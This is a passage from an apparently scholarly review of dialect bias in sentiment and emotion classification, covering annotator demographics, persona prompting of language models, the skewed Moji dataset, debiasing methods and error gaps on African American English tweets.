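The most detailed study of sentiment annotators, *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (Ding, You and colleagues, 2022), used YouTube clips rather than tweets. Annotators rated 500 clips of people talking to the camera on a scale from −3 to 3, with each clip presented as text, sound, silent video and the full clip. The study kept the ratings of 886 people in the United States. Even after extra recruitment of underrepresented groups, 73% of these annotators were women, 67% were white and 67% were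 under 30.

Ratings rose by 0.0045 points for each year of the annotator's age, so two annotators 40 years apart in age would differ by about 0.18 points on average. Gender had an effect of 0.066 points. Both effects were statistically significant but small for a seven-point scale, and ethnicity had no significant effect of its own.

Average ratings can hide differences on particular clips, so it also helps to measure agreement within groups. On the text versions, agreement (alpha) was 0.48 among women and 0.38 among everyone else, and it was lower among annotators over 40 than among younger ones.

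Ding and colleagues also tested three existing sentiment models against labels from different mixtures of annotators. They used a program to search for the mixtures that best and worst matched the dataset's original labels. One model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 72.9% between these two extremes. That model scored 77.0% when annotators were weighted to resemble the US population.

That model was also more accurate when scored against women's labels (76.8%) than against other annotators' labels (73.2%). Group size may explain part of this gap. Each version of a clip had about 15 ratings, roughly 11 from women and 4 from others, and an average of four ratings is less reliable than an average of 11.

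*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) describes and reuses data from a 2018 study of age by Díaz and colleagues. They took 121 sentences from blogs and comments by older people in which "old" described a person, and paired each with a copy that used "young" instead. The pairs can be used to test whether sentiment changes with the age of the people mentioned. Because all the raters were at least 50, the data can't be used to compare older and younger annotators.

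Kamruzzaman and colleagues modelled these ratings by giving each word a general weight for all raters and separate weights for women and men. Among the words that helped to predict the ratings, the women's and men's weights were strongly opposed, with a rank correlation of −0.633. This is weaker evidence than it seems that women and men read the words in opposite ways, because the separate weights measure only departures from the general weight, and with two groups such departures tend to point in opposite directions.

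Studies of other judgements disagree about how much annotators' backgrounds matter. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* found no significant differences between men's and women's annotations in most cases. Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on tasks such as rating politeness and offensiveness, and found that background played a significant part in their judgements.

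Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues examined sexism labels on English and Spanish tweets in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025). They attributed 92% of the variation in labels to the tweets and at most 8% to annotators' demographics.

The study's own figures suggest a different division of the variance. The variance was 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual annotators and 0.30 for language, and a model of this type has a fixed residual variance of about 3.29. Tweets therefore account for about 79% of the total and individual annotators for about 13%, which together with language makes 92%. The remaining 8% is the fixed residual, which does not measure demographics. Differences between individual annotators therefore mattered more than the published summary suggests.

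None of these studies compares AAE speakers with other readers of the same tweets, so small effects of age or gender do not show that dialect makes little difference. An annotator unfamiliar with a dialect can still give the same average ratings as everyone else.

### What the author felt and what readers perceive

The disagreements above raise the question of whether the correct label should describe the feeling of the tweet's author or the impression a typical reader gets. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues define the task as finding the author's attitude or emotional state, but later treat the sentiment other people perceive as the gold standard.

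SemEval's annotators supplied third-party labels, which show how outside readers understood a tweet. A self-label, given by the tweet's writer, would settle what the writer felt. The two labels would differ if someone happily tweeted "I can't stand you" to a close friend and four of five strangers read it as negative. A program that answered "negative" would then match the strangers' reading but be wrong about the writer's feelings. An emoji is a clue to what the writer felt, so an error on Moji is not quite the same as an error on SemEval.

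Which label is needed depends on the use:

- Measuring public opinion or finding people in distress requires the author's view.
- Predicting how an advertisement or announcement will come across requires the views of its intended audience, who may not resemble the available crowd workers.
- Moderation may require both, because a rule can depend on what the author intended as well as on how the message affects its target.

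Nakov and colleagues point out that most users of Twitter sentiment analysis want the overall share of positive and negative tweets and care little about individual authors. Random labeling errors matter less for this purpose than consistent ones, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If annotators label 20% of one group's positive tweets about a candidate as negative and never make the reverse mistake, the group's support will look too low no matter how many tweets an analyst collects.

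An author's own label is a better standard than a typical reader's for measuring whether a program misclassifies a group's tweets, because the reader could make the same mistakes as the program. However, self-labels are scarce, and authors may be unwilling or unable to explain an old tweet. Annotators from the same group are a practical substitute when the authors cannot be asked.

### Asking a language model to answer as a member of a group

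Recruiting such annotators takes time and money. A proposed cheaper alternative is to ask a language model how a person of a certain age, gender or race would rate a text. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried this on five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using the ratings from Díaz and colleagues' study. They described the raters using every combination of nine attributes, including age, race, income and political views.

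The table shows agreement with the human ratings, measured by a weighted kappa. Like alpha, this kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts near misses as partial agreement.

| Model | No description | Age only | All nine attributes | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.305 | None beat no description |
| Llama | 0.347 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.350 (gender) |
| Qwen | 0.337 | 0.315 | 0.267 | 0.357 (education, Hispanic or Latino) |
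| DeepSeek | 0.265 | 0.241 | 0.227 | 0.291 (five attributes) |
| Mistral | 0.419 | 0.405 | 0.401 | None beat no description |

Stating the rater's age lowered agreement for all five models, even though the sentences were about age. Giving all nine attributes lowered it further. Only the best results for Qwen and DeepSeek were significant improvements, and they may be due to chance. Nine attributes allow 511 combinations, so about 13 per model would look significantly better even if the descriptions made no difference.

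In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran a broader test in which 23 open models of up to 70 billion parameters rated offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets. They left out the sentiment data because all its raters were over 50.

They compared the full spread of ratings, since an average can conceal disagreement. For one comment, four men gave two ratings of 2 and two of 3 on a five-point scale, while four women gave two ratings of 1, one of 3 and one of 5. Both groups average 2.5. The researchers' similarity score is

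s = 1 − D / 4

where D is the average number of steps that ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other. Turning the men's ratings into the women's takes four steps in total, or one per rating, so s is 0.75 despite the identical averages.

Without any description, the models usually matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Adding a description helped 10 of the 11 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. In instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, it slightly raised agreement with white annotators and with men, but lowered agreement with Black and Asian annotators and with women.

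The losses were largest for offensiveness, where asking an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to Black annotators' ratings by 0.074. The loss was 0.018 for the intimacy of tweets, and there was none for politeness for any minority group. Larger models did not benefit more from the descriptions than smaller ones.

The models seem to have relied on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but describing the annotator as Black raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet describing the annotator as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

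Neither study tested the largest commercial models, which may do better, and Occhipinti and colleagues did not test sentiment. For AAE tweets, a prompt that specifies a Black reader also leaves open whether that reader speaks AAE, and adding the reader's race will not correct a model's misreadings of the dialect. To check whether the simulated answers are accurate, researchers would have to collect labels from real speakers of the dialect, at least for a sample of the tweets.

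## Classifiers trained on the Moji dataset: skew, error gaps and attempts to remove them

Researchers who want a sentiment classifier to work equally well on AAE and SAE tweets usually test their methods on Moji. Its standard training set deliberately correlates dialect with sentiment, so an ordinary classifier trained on it makes very different mistakes on the two dialects. Researchers then measure how much of that difference a method removes.

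### The skew in the standard split

The standard split has 100,000 training, 8,000 development and 8,000 test tweets. The table compares it with the larger version that LabHC shares, which comes from the same corpus.

| Set | Happy AAE | Sad AAE | Happy SAE | Sad SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training set | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Standard test set | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
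| Larger version | 73,013 | 44,023 | 1,471,427 | 652,913 |

In the standard training set, the two dialects are equally common, and so are the two sentiments, but sentiment is unevenly split within each dialect. A classifier that called every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad would label 80% of the training tweets correctly, but only half of the test tweets.

Elazar and Goldberg used skewed training sets like this one to imitate real data with a social bias, such as a collection of CVs in which few of the managers are women. That is a reasonable stress test, but the skew does not come from Twitter. In the larger version, AAE makes up only 5.2% of the tweets, and AAE tweets are 7 percentage points less likely than SAE tweets to be positive (62.4% against 69.3%). In the standard training set, the association is reversed and much stronger, with AAE tweets 60 points more likely to be positive.

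A stricter cut-off for dialect barely changes this. When LabHC kept only tweets with a dialect score above 90%, the positive shares were 62.6% and 69.3%. The larger version is not a random sample of Twitter either, since it contains only tweets with a listed emoji and a high dialect score, but it is closer to what a tool would process in use. The error gaps below mainly show how a strong artificial association affects classifiers.

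### Dialect information inside the classifiers

A classifier can treat dialects differently only if it has some information about dialect. To measure how much of this information leaks into a sentiment classifier, Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict sentiment, then trained a second classifier, the attacker, to predict the dialect label from the network's internal representations.

The attacker was right 64.5% of the time with balanced training data and 73.5% with skewed data, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker itself always trained on balanced data, so it could not score well by working out the sentiment and inferring the dialect from that. An attacker using DeepMoji's numbers did best, identifying the dialect label 84.7% of the time. This was about as often as a classifier that read the text itself, although DeepMoji had learned only to predict emoji.

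A tweet's topic, as well as its grammar, evidently helps to reveal its dialect label. Elazar and Goldberg looked for tweets whose label nearly all of ten attacker classifiers predicted correctly, even after training designed to hide it. The AAE examples include "Going over Bae house", which has dialect features, while the SAE examples include "I want to be tan again" and a complaint about two hours of Spanish homework.

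The researchers also combined parts of two networks, one that leaked a lot and one that leaked little. The part that reads words in sequence contributed more to the leakage than the stored representations of single words. The attacker reached 67.8% with the leaky sequence reader and the better-protected word representations, and 59.3% with the opposite combination. Deleting a list of dialect words from the vocabulary would therefore probably not remove the leakage.

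#### The 2019 re-examination

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned whether leakage results of this kind hold for new data. They repeated the experiments on gender and age, in which the network had learned to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, but not the sentiment experiment.

Without debiasing, the researchers' attacker classifiers correctly identified gender in 56.8% of held-out PAN16 tweets and age group in 67.9%. Gender accuracy fell to 50.9% on tweets from 100 other authors and 50.4% on hotel reviews. Age accuracy was similarly low on other kinds of text, at 51.0% on the reviews. The researchers concluded that the attackers had learned patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about anyone else.

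This objection is serious for the gender results, because PAN16 covers so few users, but much weaker for the dialect results. The corpus behind Moji has 2.8 million users, and the dialect labels depend partly on the words, so a classifier should find similar clues in new tweets. Elazar and Goldberg tested this. After they trained a network to hide dialect, an attacker still reached 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets that the network had never seen. However, those tweets came from the same corpus, and an attacker might do worse on tweets from another year.

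Leakage shows that dialect information is available to a classifier, but not that the classifier uses it. The error gap is a more direct measure.

### How the gap grows with the skew

*Null It Out* describes an experiment that varied only the mix of dialects within each sentiment. In the 70% setting, for example, 70% of the happy tweets and 30% of the sad ones were in AAE. The classifier was a small network that took DeepMoji's encodings of the tweets as input. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

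| AAE share of happy tweets | TPR gap | Reported accuracy | Estimated accuracy on balanced tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 76% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.29 | 78% | 75% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 81% | 73% |
| 80% | 0.45 | 84% | 71% |

The gap more than doubles as the skew grows, yet the reported accuracy rises. This would happen if the tweets used for testing had the same skew as the training tweets, because dialect would then be a useful clue to the answer. The accuracy on a balanced set can be estimated by assuming that the gap is equally large for happy and sad tweets. If *A* is the reported accuracy, *s* the AAE share of happy tweets and *G* the gap, it is

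A − (s − 0.5) × G

At 80% this gives 0.84 − 0.3 × 0.45, or about 71%. Later studies that used the balanced test set measured about 72%, which supports the estimate. So the classifier seems to get worse at classifying sentiment as the skew grows, while a skewed test set makes it appear more accurate.

In their 2022 comparison, Han and colleagues measured 72.5% accuracy and a gap of 39.2 points on the standard split. If the errors are symmetric between happy and sad tweets, the classifier recognises about 92% of happy AAE tweets but only about 53% of happy SAE tweets, and these rates are swapped for sad tweets.

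### The gap that remains in balanced data

In the first row of the table, dialect does not predict sentiment, yet the gap is still 19 points. Han and colleagues also found that an ordinary classifier was fairer when AAE supplied 40% of the happy tweets than when it supplied 50%. If the classifier were only worse at interpreting AAE, reducing AAE's share of the happy tweets should not help. The improvement suggests that, after balanced training, the classifier still leans towards calling AAE tweets happy and SAE tweets sad, and that a mild skew in the other direction cancels part of this.

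There are at least three possible causes.

The classifier's only input is the DeepMoji encoder's representation of each tweet. Balancing Moji does not change the 1.2 billion tweets used to train DeepMoji, of which AAE was presumably a small minority. DeepMoji may represent AAE less precisely, or it may associate common AAE spellings with cheerful emoji. Running another encoder on the same tweets would test this. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) tried a newer encoder on a different dataset but left Moji out because they did not have its raw text. LabHC's version includes the text, so the comparison is possible.

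Vocabulary may explain part of the error gap, since a word may be playful in one dialect and hostile in the other. A classifier that applies a single rule to both will then misread one group's tweets, however many each group supplies. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) gave their classifier a shared component and a separate component for each dialect, along with the dialect label of each tweet. Their reweighted classifier had a gap of 21.5 points without these components and 13.8 with them. This fits the vocabulary explanation, but a model given the dialect can also correct for other differences between the groups, including differences in how their tweets are labelled.

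Label errors could also explain the gap. If the emoji-based labels wrongly mark more AAE jokes than SAE jokes as sad, a classifier that correctly predicts "happy" for those jokes will appear to over-predict "happy" for AAE. This fits the direction of the gap as well as the other explanations do.

The published results do not show how much each cause contributes. Running two encoders on a sample of tweets that speakers of each dialect had relabelled would help considerably in separating the causes.

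### Training with very few AAE tweets

Half of the tweets in the standard split are in AAE. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) used a much smaller share, with 1,000 AAE tweets and 60,000 SAE tweets from the same corpus. Each group was half positive and half negative, so dialect was not correlated with sentiment.

They compared ordinary training with differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. For each tweet in a batch, the program calculates how the network should change to do better on that tweet. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds random noise to the total, and then adjusts the network.

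Shrinking large changes to the network and adding noise can both hurt a small group. A network tends to do worse on unfamiliar tweets, so learning from them requires large changes, which the program shrinks. A small group also has few tweets to outweigh the noise. A random batch of 256 tweets from this dataset would contain about four in African American English (AAE).

All the models learned the SAE tweets almost perfectly. Accuracy on AAE tweets fell much further with private training than with ordinary training. The size of the drop appears only in a chart.

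The experiment is weaker evidence about AAE than it seems, because the researchers made the task easier after the private model had not matched the ordinary one in two days of training. They gave 90% of the tweets an extra emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect. To do well, a network mostly had to learn what four symbols meant, and each AAE symbol appeared in about 450 tweets, compared with 27,000 for each SAE symbol. The result shows that private training is bad at learning rare patterns, but the experiment does not measure how much accuracy AAE speakers would lose on ordinary tweets.

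The same researchers showed the effect more cleanly with handwritten digits. When they cut the training examples of the digit 8 to 500, accuracy on 8s was 97% with ordinary training but only 77% with private training. Accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its examples, was 99% and 98% respectively.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy on two other datasets. The survey *SoK* (2023) cites work in which accuracy fell unequally even when the groups differed only slightly in size.

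### How the remedies work

The methods researchers have tried on Moji change the training data, the training process or the finished representation of each tweet. Nearly all need a dialect label for every training tweet, but most do not need one when the classifier is in use.

#### Balancing the training data

Downsampling discards tweets until all four combinations are equally common. In the standard split, it keeps 10,000 tweets from each and discards the other 60,000.

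Reweighting keeps every tweet but makes some count more. The weight of a tweet with sentiment y and dialect z is

w(y, z) = 0.25 / p(y, z)

where p(y, z) is the share of training tweets with that combination. Happy AAE and sad SAE tweets get a weight of 0.25 / 0.4, or 0.625. The two rarer combinations get 0.25 / 0.1, or 2.5, so a mistake on one of them costs four times as much.

During training, a method called FairBatch repeatedly checks which dialect the classifier does worse on within each sentiment and draws more of that dialect's tweets for the next batches.

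#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to produce a representation from which nobody can tell the dialect. It repeats these steps:

1. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers.
2. One classifier predicts the sentiment from the numbers, and another, the adversary, predicts the dialect.
3. The program adjusts the adversary to make it better at predicting dialect.
4. It adjusts the encoder to help the sentiment classifier and hinder the adversary.

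In symbols, the encoder minimises

L(sentiment) − λ × L(dialect)

where L is the size of the errors on each task and λ sets how much weight hiding the dialect gets.

An adversary's failure during training doesn't prove that the encoder has removed the protected information. In the balanced experiment by Elazar and Goldberg, the adversary ended at 49.0%, no better than guessing, but a new attacker with the same design reached 56.0% on the same tweets. The encoder had learned to defeat the particular adversary it was trained against. Training against five adversaries lowered the new attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but sentiment accuracy fell to 63.8%, from 67.4% with no adversary. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the sentiment task at all. A later variant, diverse adversarial training, uses several adversaries and encourages them to rely on different features.

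#### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* introduced a method that removes dialect information after the network has learned the sentiment task:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict dialect from the network's numbers. It finds a direction **w** along which AAE and SAE tweets differ.
2. Remove from every tweet's numbers **x** the part that lies along that direction, which leaves **x** − (**w**·**x** / **w**·**w**) **w**.
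3. Train a new linear classifier on what is left, and remove the direction it finds.
4. Stop when a linear classifier can no longer predict the dialect.
5. Retrain the last layer of the sentiment classifier on the cleaned numbers.

Suppose a tweet is represented by the numbers (3, 4) and **w** is (1, 0). Removing the part along **w** leaves (0, 4), so any classifier that relied on the first number no longer works. Real data needs many rounds of removal because many directions carry information about dialect. Han and colleagues used 300 rounds on Moji.

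In the tweet experiments, each round used tweets from only one sentiment class, chosen at random, because the TPR gap arises within a class. If a round used all the tweets, dialect could seem to have disappeared from the whole dataset but still be easy to detect among the happy tweets.

The method's main weakness is that it removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. In a separate test on word representations, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender associations from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

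On tweets, the method reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 at the strongest skew, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss was unavoidable if the test tweets were skewed too, because dialect helps predict sentiment in such tweets and a classifier that ignores it can't use that information. With balanced data, the gap fell only from 0.19 to 0.16.

#### Equal-opportunity losses

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, put the fairness goal directly into the quantity that training minimises:

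L(total) = L + λ × Σ |L(y, z) − L(y)|

L is the average error over all tweets in the batch, L(y) is the average for sentiment y, and L(y, z) is the average for sentiment y and dialect z. The sum covers all four combinations of sentiment and dialect. If the average error is 0.2 on happy AAE tweets and 0.8 on the same number of happy SAE tweets, L(happy) is 0.5. Each dialect's average differs from L(happy) by 0.3, so the happy tweets add 0.6 to the sum.

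The penalty gives more weight to the dialect with the larger error and less to the other. When λ is large, the weight of the better-served dialect can become negative, and training then favors higher error on that dialect. The gap can therefore shrink without any improvement for the worse-served dialect.

A second version replaces L(y) with L, which also evens out the errors between happy and sad tweets. Both versions only approximate the TPR gap, because the loss depends on the network's confidence, whereas the TPR counts a correct answer the same at 51% confidence as at 99%.

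#### A method from 2025

In Wasserstein Fair Classification, Leteno and colleagues first train a network to predict dialect (88.5% accuracy on Moji) and freeze its weights. They then train the sentiment network with a penalty for any statistical dependence between the two networks' internal representations.

A third network estimates that dependence by comparing real pairs, in which both sets of numbers come from the same tweet, with shuffled pairs, in which they come from different tweets. If it cannot distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, the sentiment network's numbers cannot be used to predict the dialect network's.

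The dialect network can in principle learn from another dataset, so the training tweets would not need dialect labels. The researchers showed that this works for gender in short online biographies but did not try it for dialect.

### Results on the standard test set

In the table, a smaller gap is better. The accuracies and the first column of gaps come from the 2022 comparison, except in the last row, which gives Leteno and colleagues' own result.

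| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap, Han and colleagues (2022) | TPR gap, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72.5% | 39.2 | 40.2 |
| Downsampling | 75.9% | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Reweighting | 76.0% | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| FairBatch | 75.0% | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| Adversarial training | 75.1% | 9.6 | – |
| Diverse adversarial training | 75.7% | 10.1 | 30.6 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 73.2% | 18.0 | 36.8 |
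| Equal-opportunity loss, within each sentiment | 75.1% | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| Equal-opportunity loss, across sentiments | 75.6% | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| Wasserstein Fair Classification (Leteno and colleagues) | 75.2% | 8.6 | – |

Every method reduces the gap and raises accuracy, but the accuracy gain depends on the test set being balanced. The untreated classifier has learned that AAE tweets are usually happy, which leads to errors on the balanced test set, so dropping this rule improves both measures. On a test set with the same skew as the training data, dropping it would lower accuracy.

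Downsampling and reweighting remove about two thirds of the gap by undoing the skew that researchers had put into the training data. More elaborate methods improve on them by about 5 points at most and can be far slower. In *Balancing out Bias*, reweighting took slightly less time than ordinary training, adversarial training took 36 times as long, and diverse adversarial training took 109 times as long.

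The two columns of gaps differ most for diverse adversarial training and nullspace projection. Shen and colleagues note that both methods later did better when researchers put more effort into tuning them. The studies also differ in how they chose settings: Shen and colleagues kept accuracy close to the best they could get, while Han and colleagues looked for the best combination of accuracy and fairness. Even the untreated classifier's gap varies, from 31 points in *Balancing out Bias* to 45 in *Null It Out*. A new method that beats an old one by a few points may only have been tuned more carefully.

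A useless classifier can also get a good combined score. When Leteno and colleagues gave their penalty very little weight, their selection rule picked a version that had a gap of 0.5 points only because it was guessing, with an accuracy of 50.4%.

#### Small gaps with high leakage

The 2025 study also collects leakage figures for several methods, using an attacker like the one described above.

| Method | TPR gap | Leakage |
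|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38.8 | 87.9% |
| Wasserstein Fair Classification | 8.6 | 86.9% |
| Separate components for each dialect, with reweighting | 9.9 | 100% |
| A contrastive method, which pulls tweets with the same sentiment together and pushes tweets in the same dialect apart | 11.9 | 54.2% |

Three methods with similar error gaps have leakage of 54%, 87% and 100%. Leakage, or how easily an attacker can recover the dialect, is therefore a very poor indicator of how unequal the errors are. The model with 100% leakage receives the dialect label as an input, which it uses to treat the groups more equally.

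A model with separate components for each dialect still needs balanced training. In *Balancing out Bias*, the version trained without reweighting had a gap of 65.2 points, about twice that of an ordinary classifier, because access to dialect labels made the skew in the training data easier to learn.

### When the mix of tweets changes

Han and colleagues retrained eight methods on many versions of Moji while keeping the test set fixed. When happy and sad tweets were equally common, most methods performed about equally well at any degree of dialect skew, except nullspace projection and the classifier trained without debiasing.

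The ranking changed when one sentiment was more common than the other. When 90% of the training tweets were happy, reweighting and the equal-opportunity loss across sentiments had the best accuracy and the best balance of accuracy and fairness, regardless of the dialect skew. Most of the other methods lost accuracy as the sentiments became more unequal. When the sentiments were unequal but there was no dialect skew, every classifier had a gap of roughly 10 to 18 points, including the one trained without a remedy.

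The best method differed on other datasets. Adversarial methods did best at predicting occupations from biographies in some of the mixes. Nullspace projection, the weakest method on Moji, did best at rating the sentiment of 2,883 Facebook posts by women and men. The researchers concluded that no method is best everywhere and that testing on the standard datasets alone is not enough to choose one.

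*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) reports a similar dependence on the data in hate speech detection. Two debiasing techniques barely changed the gap in false positive rates between dialects when hate speech was unevenly spread across them. The techniques seemed to work much better when both dialects had the same mix of classes.

In every version of Moji that Han and colleagues tried, AAE tweets made up at least 18% of the training data, compared with 5.2% in the larger version. The simple remedies would be much more drastic there. Downsampling every combination of sentiment and dialect to the size of the rarest would discard 92% of the tweets. Reweighting would make each sad AAE tweet count about 33 times as much as a happy SAE tweet, compared with at most four times in the standard split, so a wrong label on a sad AAE tweet would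 do correspondingly more damage.

### A smaller gap measured with emoji-derived labels

All the gaps above are measured against emoji-derived labels, so if those labels are wrong more often for one dialect, a gap of zero is the wrong target.

Suppose that 5% of one group's "sad" labels and 20% of the other's are wrong, and that these label errors are independent of the classifier's errors. If the classifier agrees with 75% of the "sad" labels in both groups, the measured gap is zero. But the formula for noisy labels given earlier implies that it correctly classifies about 78% of these tweets in the first group and 92% in the second. A method that closed the measured gap would therefore have created a real gap of about 14 points.

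Some remedies could make this worse. FairBatch and the equal-opportunity losses give more weight to whichever dialect has the larger errors, whatever the cause. If the cause is wrong labels, they train the network to fit those labels more closely.

The fall from about 39 points to about 10 is nevertheless too large for wrong labels to explain. The test labels are the same across methods, so the classifiers' predictions must have changed. If the errors on happy and sad tweets mirror each other, the untreated classifier classifies about 70% of the AAE test tweets as happy and 30% of the SAE ones. With a gap of 10 points, the shares are about 55% and 45%. This comparison holds even if individual tweets are mislabelled, as long as the two groups of test tweets are roughly equally happy.

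The last 10 points are harder to interpret, because a moderate difference in label noise could produce a gap of that size or hide one. Differences of a point or two between methods could also be due to chance, because with 2,000 test tweets for each combination, the gap for one sentiment has a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

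## Error gaps between dialects in sentiment and emotion tools

Labels from speakers of the dialect avoid some of the uncertainty of Moji's emoji-derived labels. Dorn and colleagues collected such labels for emotion detection, which identifies particular feelings, such as anger or joy, rather than a text's overall sentiment. Other researchers don't need correct labels because they check whether a tool gives a message the same score in AAE and in SAE.

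### Anger and joy in tweets from Los Angeles

Dorn and colleagues selected 875 tweets for annotation from their 2.7 million Los Angeles tweets of 2010 to 2014. About half of the 875 had a high dialect density score. The three in-group annotators were African Americans who speak AAE, and the nine out-group annotators did not speak it. Each annotator marked seven emotions as absent, slight or strong.

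Agreement on emotions was low, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32. Annotators agreed more on anger than on most emotions, with a kappa of 0.71 in the in-group and 0.50 in the out-group. For joy, kappa was 0.50 in both groups. In-group annotators generally saw more emotion than out-group annotators, whatever the dialect, but the out-group saw disgust more often in high-density tweets.

The researchers took the correct labels for high-density tweets from in-group annotators alone, and those for the remaining tweets from everyone who had read them. They then tested seven tools. Three of these (a word list and small versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek) hardly agreed with people more often than chance. The other four were:

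- SpanEmo, an emotion classifier popular in social media research
- a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions, a dataset with 27 emotions
- GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024
- Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with further training on folk tales, oral histories and community publications

The first three columns of figures below are ratios. A ratio of 2 means the tool made the error twice as often on high-density tweets as on the others. A dash means the researchers give no figure.

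| Tool | Anger where there was none | Disgust where there was none | Missed joy | Overall FPR for anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 12% |
| Latimer | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 11% |
| RoBERTa | 2.3 | 2.5 | – | 15% |
| SpanEmo | 2.3 | – | 1.8 | 37% |

SpanEmo is tied for the smallest ratio of AAE to SAE false positive rates for anger, but it has the largest gap in percentage points. It detected anger in 25% of SAE tweets that annotators judged to have none, and in 60% of such AAE tweets. GPT-4o-mini's false positive rates, estimated from its ratio and overall rate, are roughly 7% for SAE and 20% for AAE.

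Average scores do not show these differences. Across all emotions, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 57% on high-density tweets and 55% on the whole sample, and its recall was 69% and 70%, respectively. Precision can stay level when the false positive rate is higher on one set of tweets if anger is also more common in that set, because correct detections then rise along with false ones.

### Objections to the comparison

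The most serious problem with the design is that the annotators change with the dialect. Of the high-density tweets, 76% had two in-group annotators and 24% had only one. The other tweets had 3.4 annotators on average, most of whom probably came from the larger out-group. A difference in error rates could therefore come from how the annotators label.

The likely effect of using in-group labels on the measured gaps depends on the emotion. In-group annotators saw more joy and less disgust in high-density tweets than the out-group did. Their labels therefore leave more joy for a tool to miss and more tweets in which a prediction of disgust would be wrong, both of which increase the measured gaps. In-group annotators also saw more anger, which reduces the gap for that emotion because a prediction of anger would be wrong in fewer tweets.

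However, the tools' output also matched the out-group's labels more closely than the in-group's for all three emotions. Scoring only the AAE tweets against in-group labels could therefore make the tools look worse on those tweets, even for anger. Scoring both sets of tweets against the same three in-group annotators, who also labelled some of the SAE tweets, would settle this, but the study does not report that comparison.

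The missed-joy ratio is also imprecise. GPT-4o-mini missed joy in 9% of joyful tweets overall, so a ratio of 4 implies that it missed joy in about 4% of joyful SAE tweets and 16% of joyful AAE tweets. If the sample had 100 joyful tweets in each dialect, the model would have missed 4 and 16 of them, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 11. The researchers also counted joy as present in 8 high-density tweets where one annotator saw strong joy and another saw none. With so few misses, those 8 tweets could change the ratio noticeably.

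Chance cannot explain SpanEmo's 35-point anger gap. Even with only 150 tweets without anger in each set, the margin of error would be about 10 points. But the size of the gap depends on the threshold the researchers chose, which counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it 0.05 or higher. This low threshold allows weak evidence to count as anger, and a higher one would lower the false positive rates for both sets. GPT-4o-mini names emotions directly, so the threshold does not affect its results.

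Swearing could also explain part of the gap. Because profanity counts towards the dialect density score, the AAE sample probably contains more of it than the SAE sample. A program that treats every swear word as a sign of anger would produce a gap between the samples even if it handled AAE grammar perfectly. Comparing tweets with similar amounts of swearing would show how much of the gap remains.

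The tweets in one set may also be harder to judge than those in the other. An FPR is calculated only on tweets without anger, but some of those are closer to anger than others. If more of the high-density tweets contain mild irritation or mock insults, a tool will make more mistakes on them for reasons that have little to do with dialect.

The tweets are at least twelve years old, and much stronger language models have replaced the ones in the study. Newer models may recognise more AAE, but slang has changed, so the gap on today's tweets could be larger or smaller.

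The anger finding holds up best. Among tweets in which annotators had seen no anger, four tools, including ordinary classifiers and language models, labeled high-density tweets as angry more than twice as often as other tweets. In-group annotators readily saw anger, so this gap is harder to dismiss as a product of the labels. The evidence for the exact size of the joy gap is much weaker, and the study does not show how much of the anger gap would remain in AAE without swearing.

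#### Which features affect the labels

Dorn and colleagues also estimated how strongly each dialect feature was linked to the emotions that annotators and tools identified. They ran a separate regression for each emotion and each annotator or tool, then averaged the absolute values of the coefficients.

| Feature | In-group | Out-group | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
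| *Ass* in expressions such as "I divorced his ass" | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The out-group reacted more strongly than the in-group to both the n-word and *ass*, and the tools reacted most strongly to *ass*. The tools' reaction to the n-word was much closer to the in-group's than to the out-group's. These averages include only statistically significant coefficients, which tends to exaggerate effects, and the in-group has only three people.

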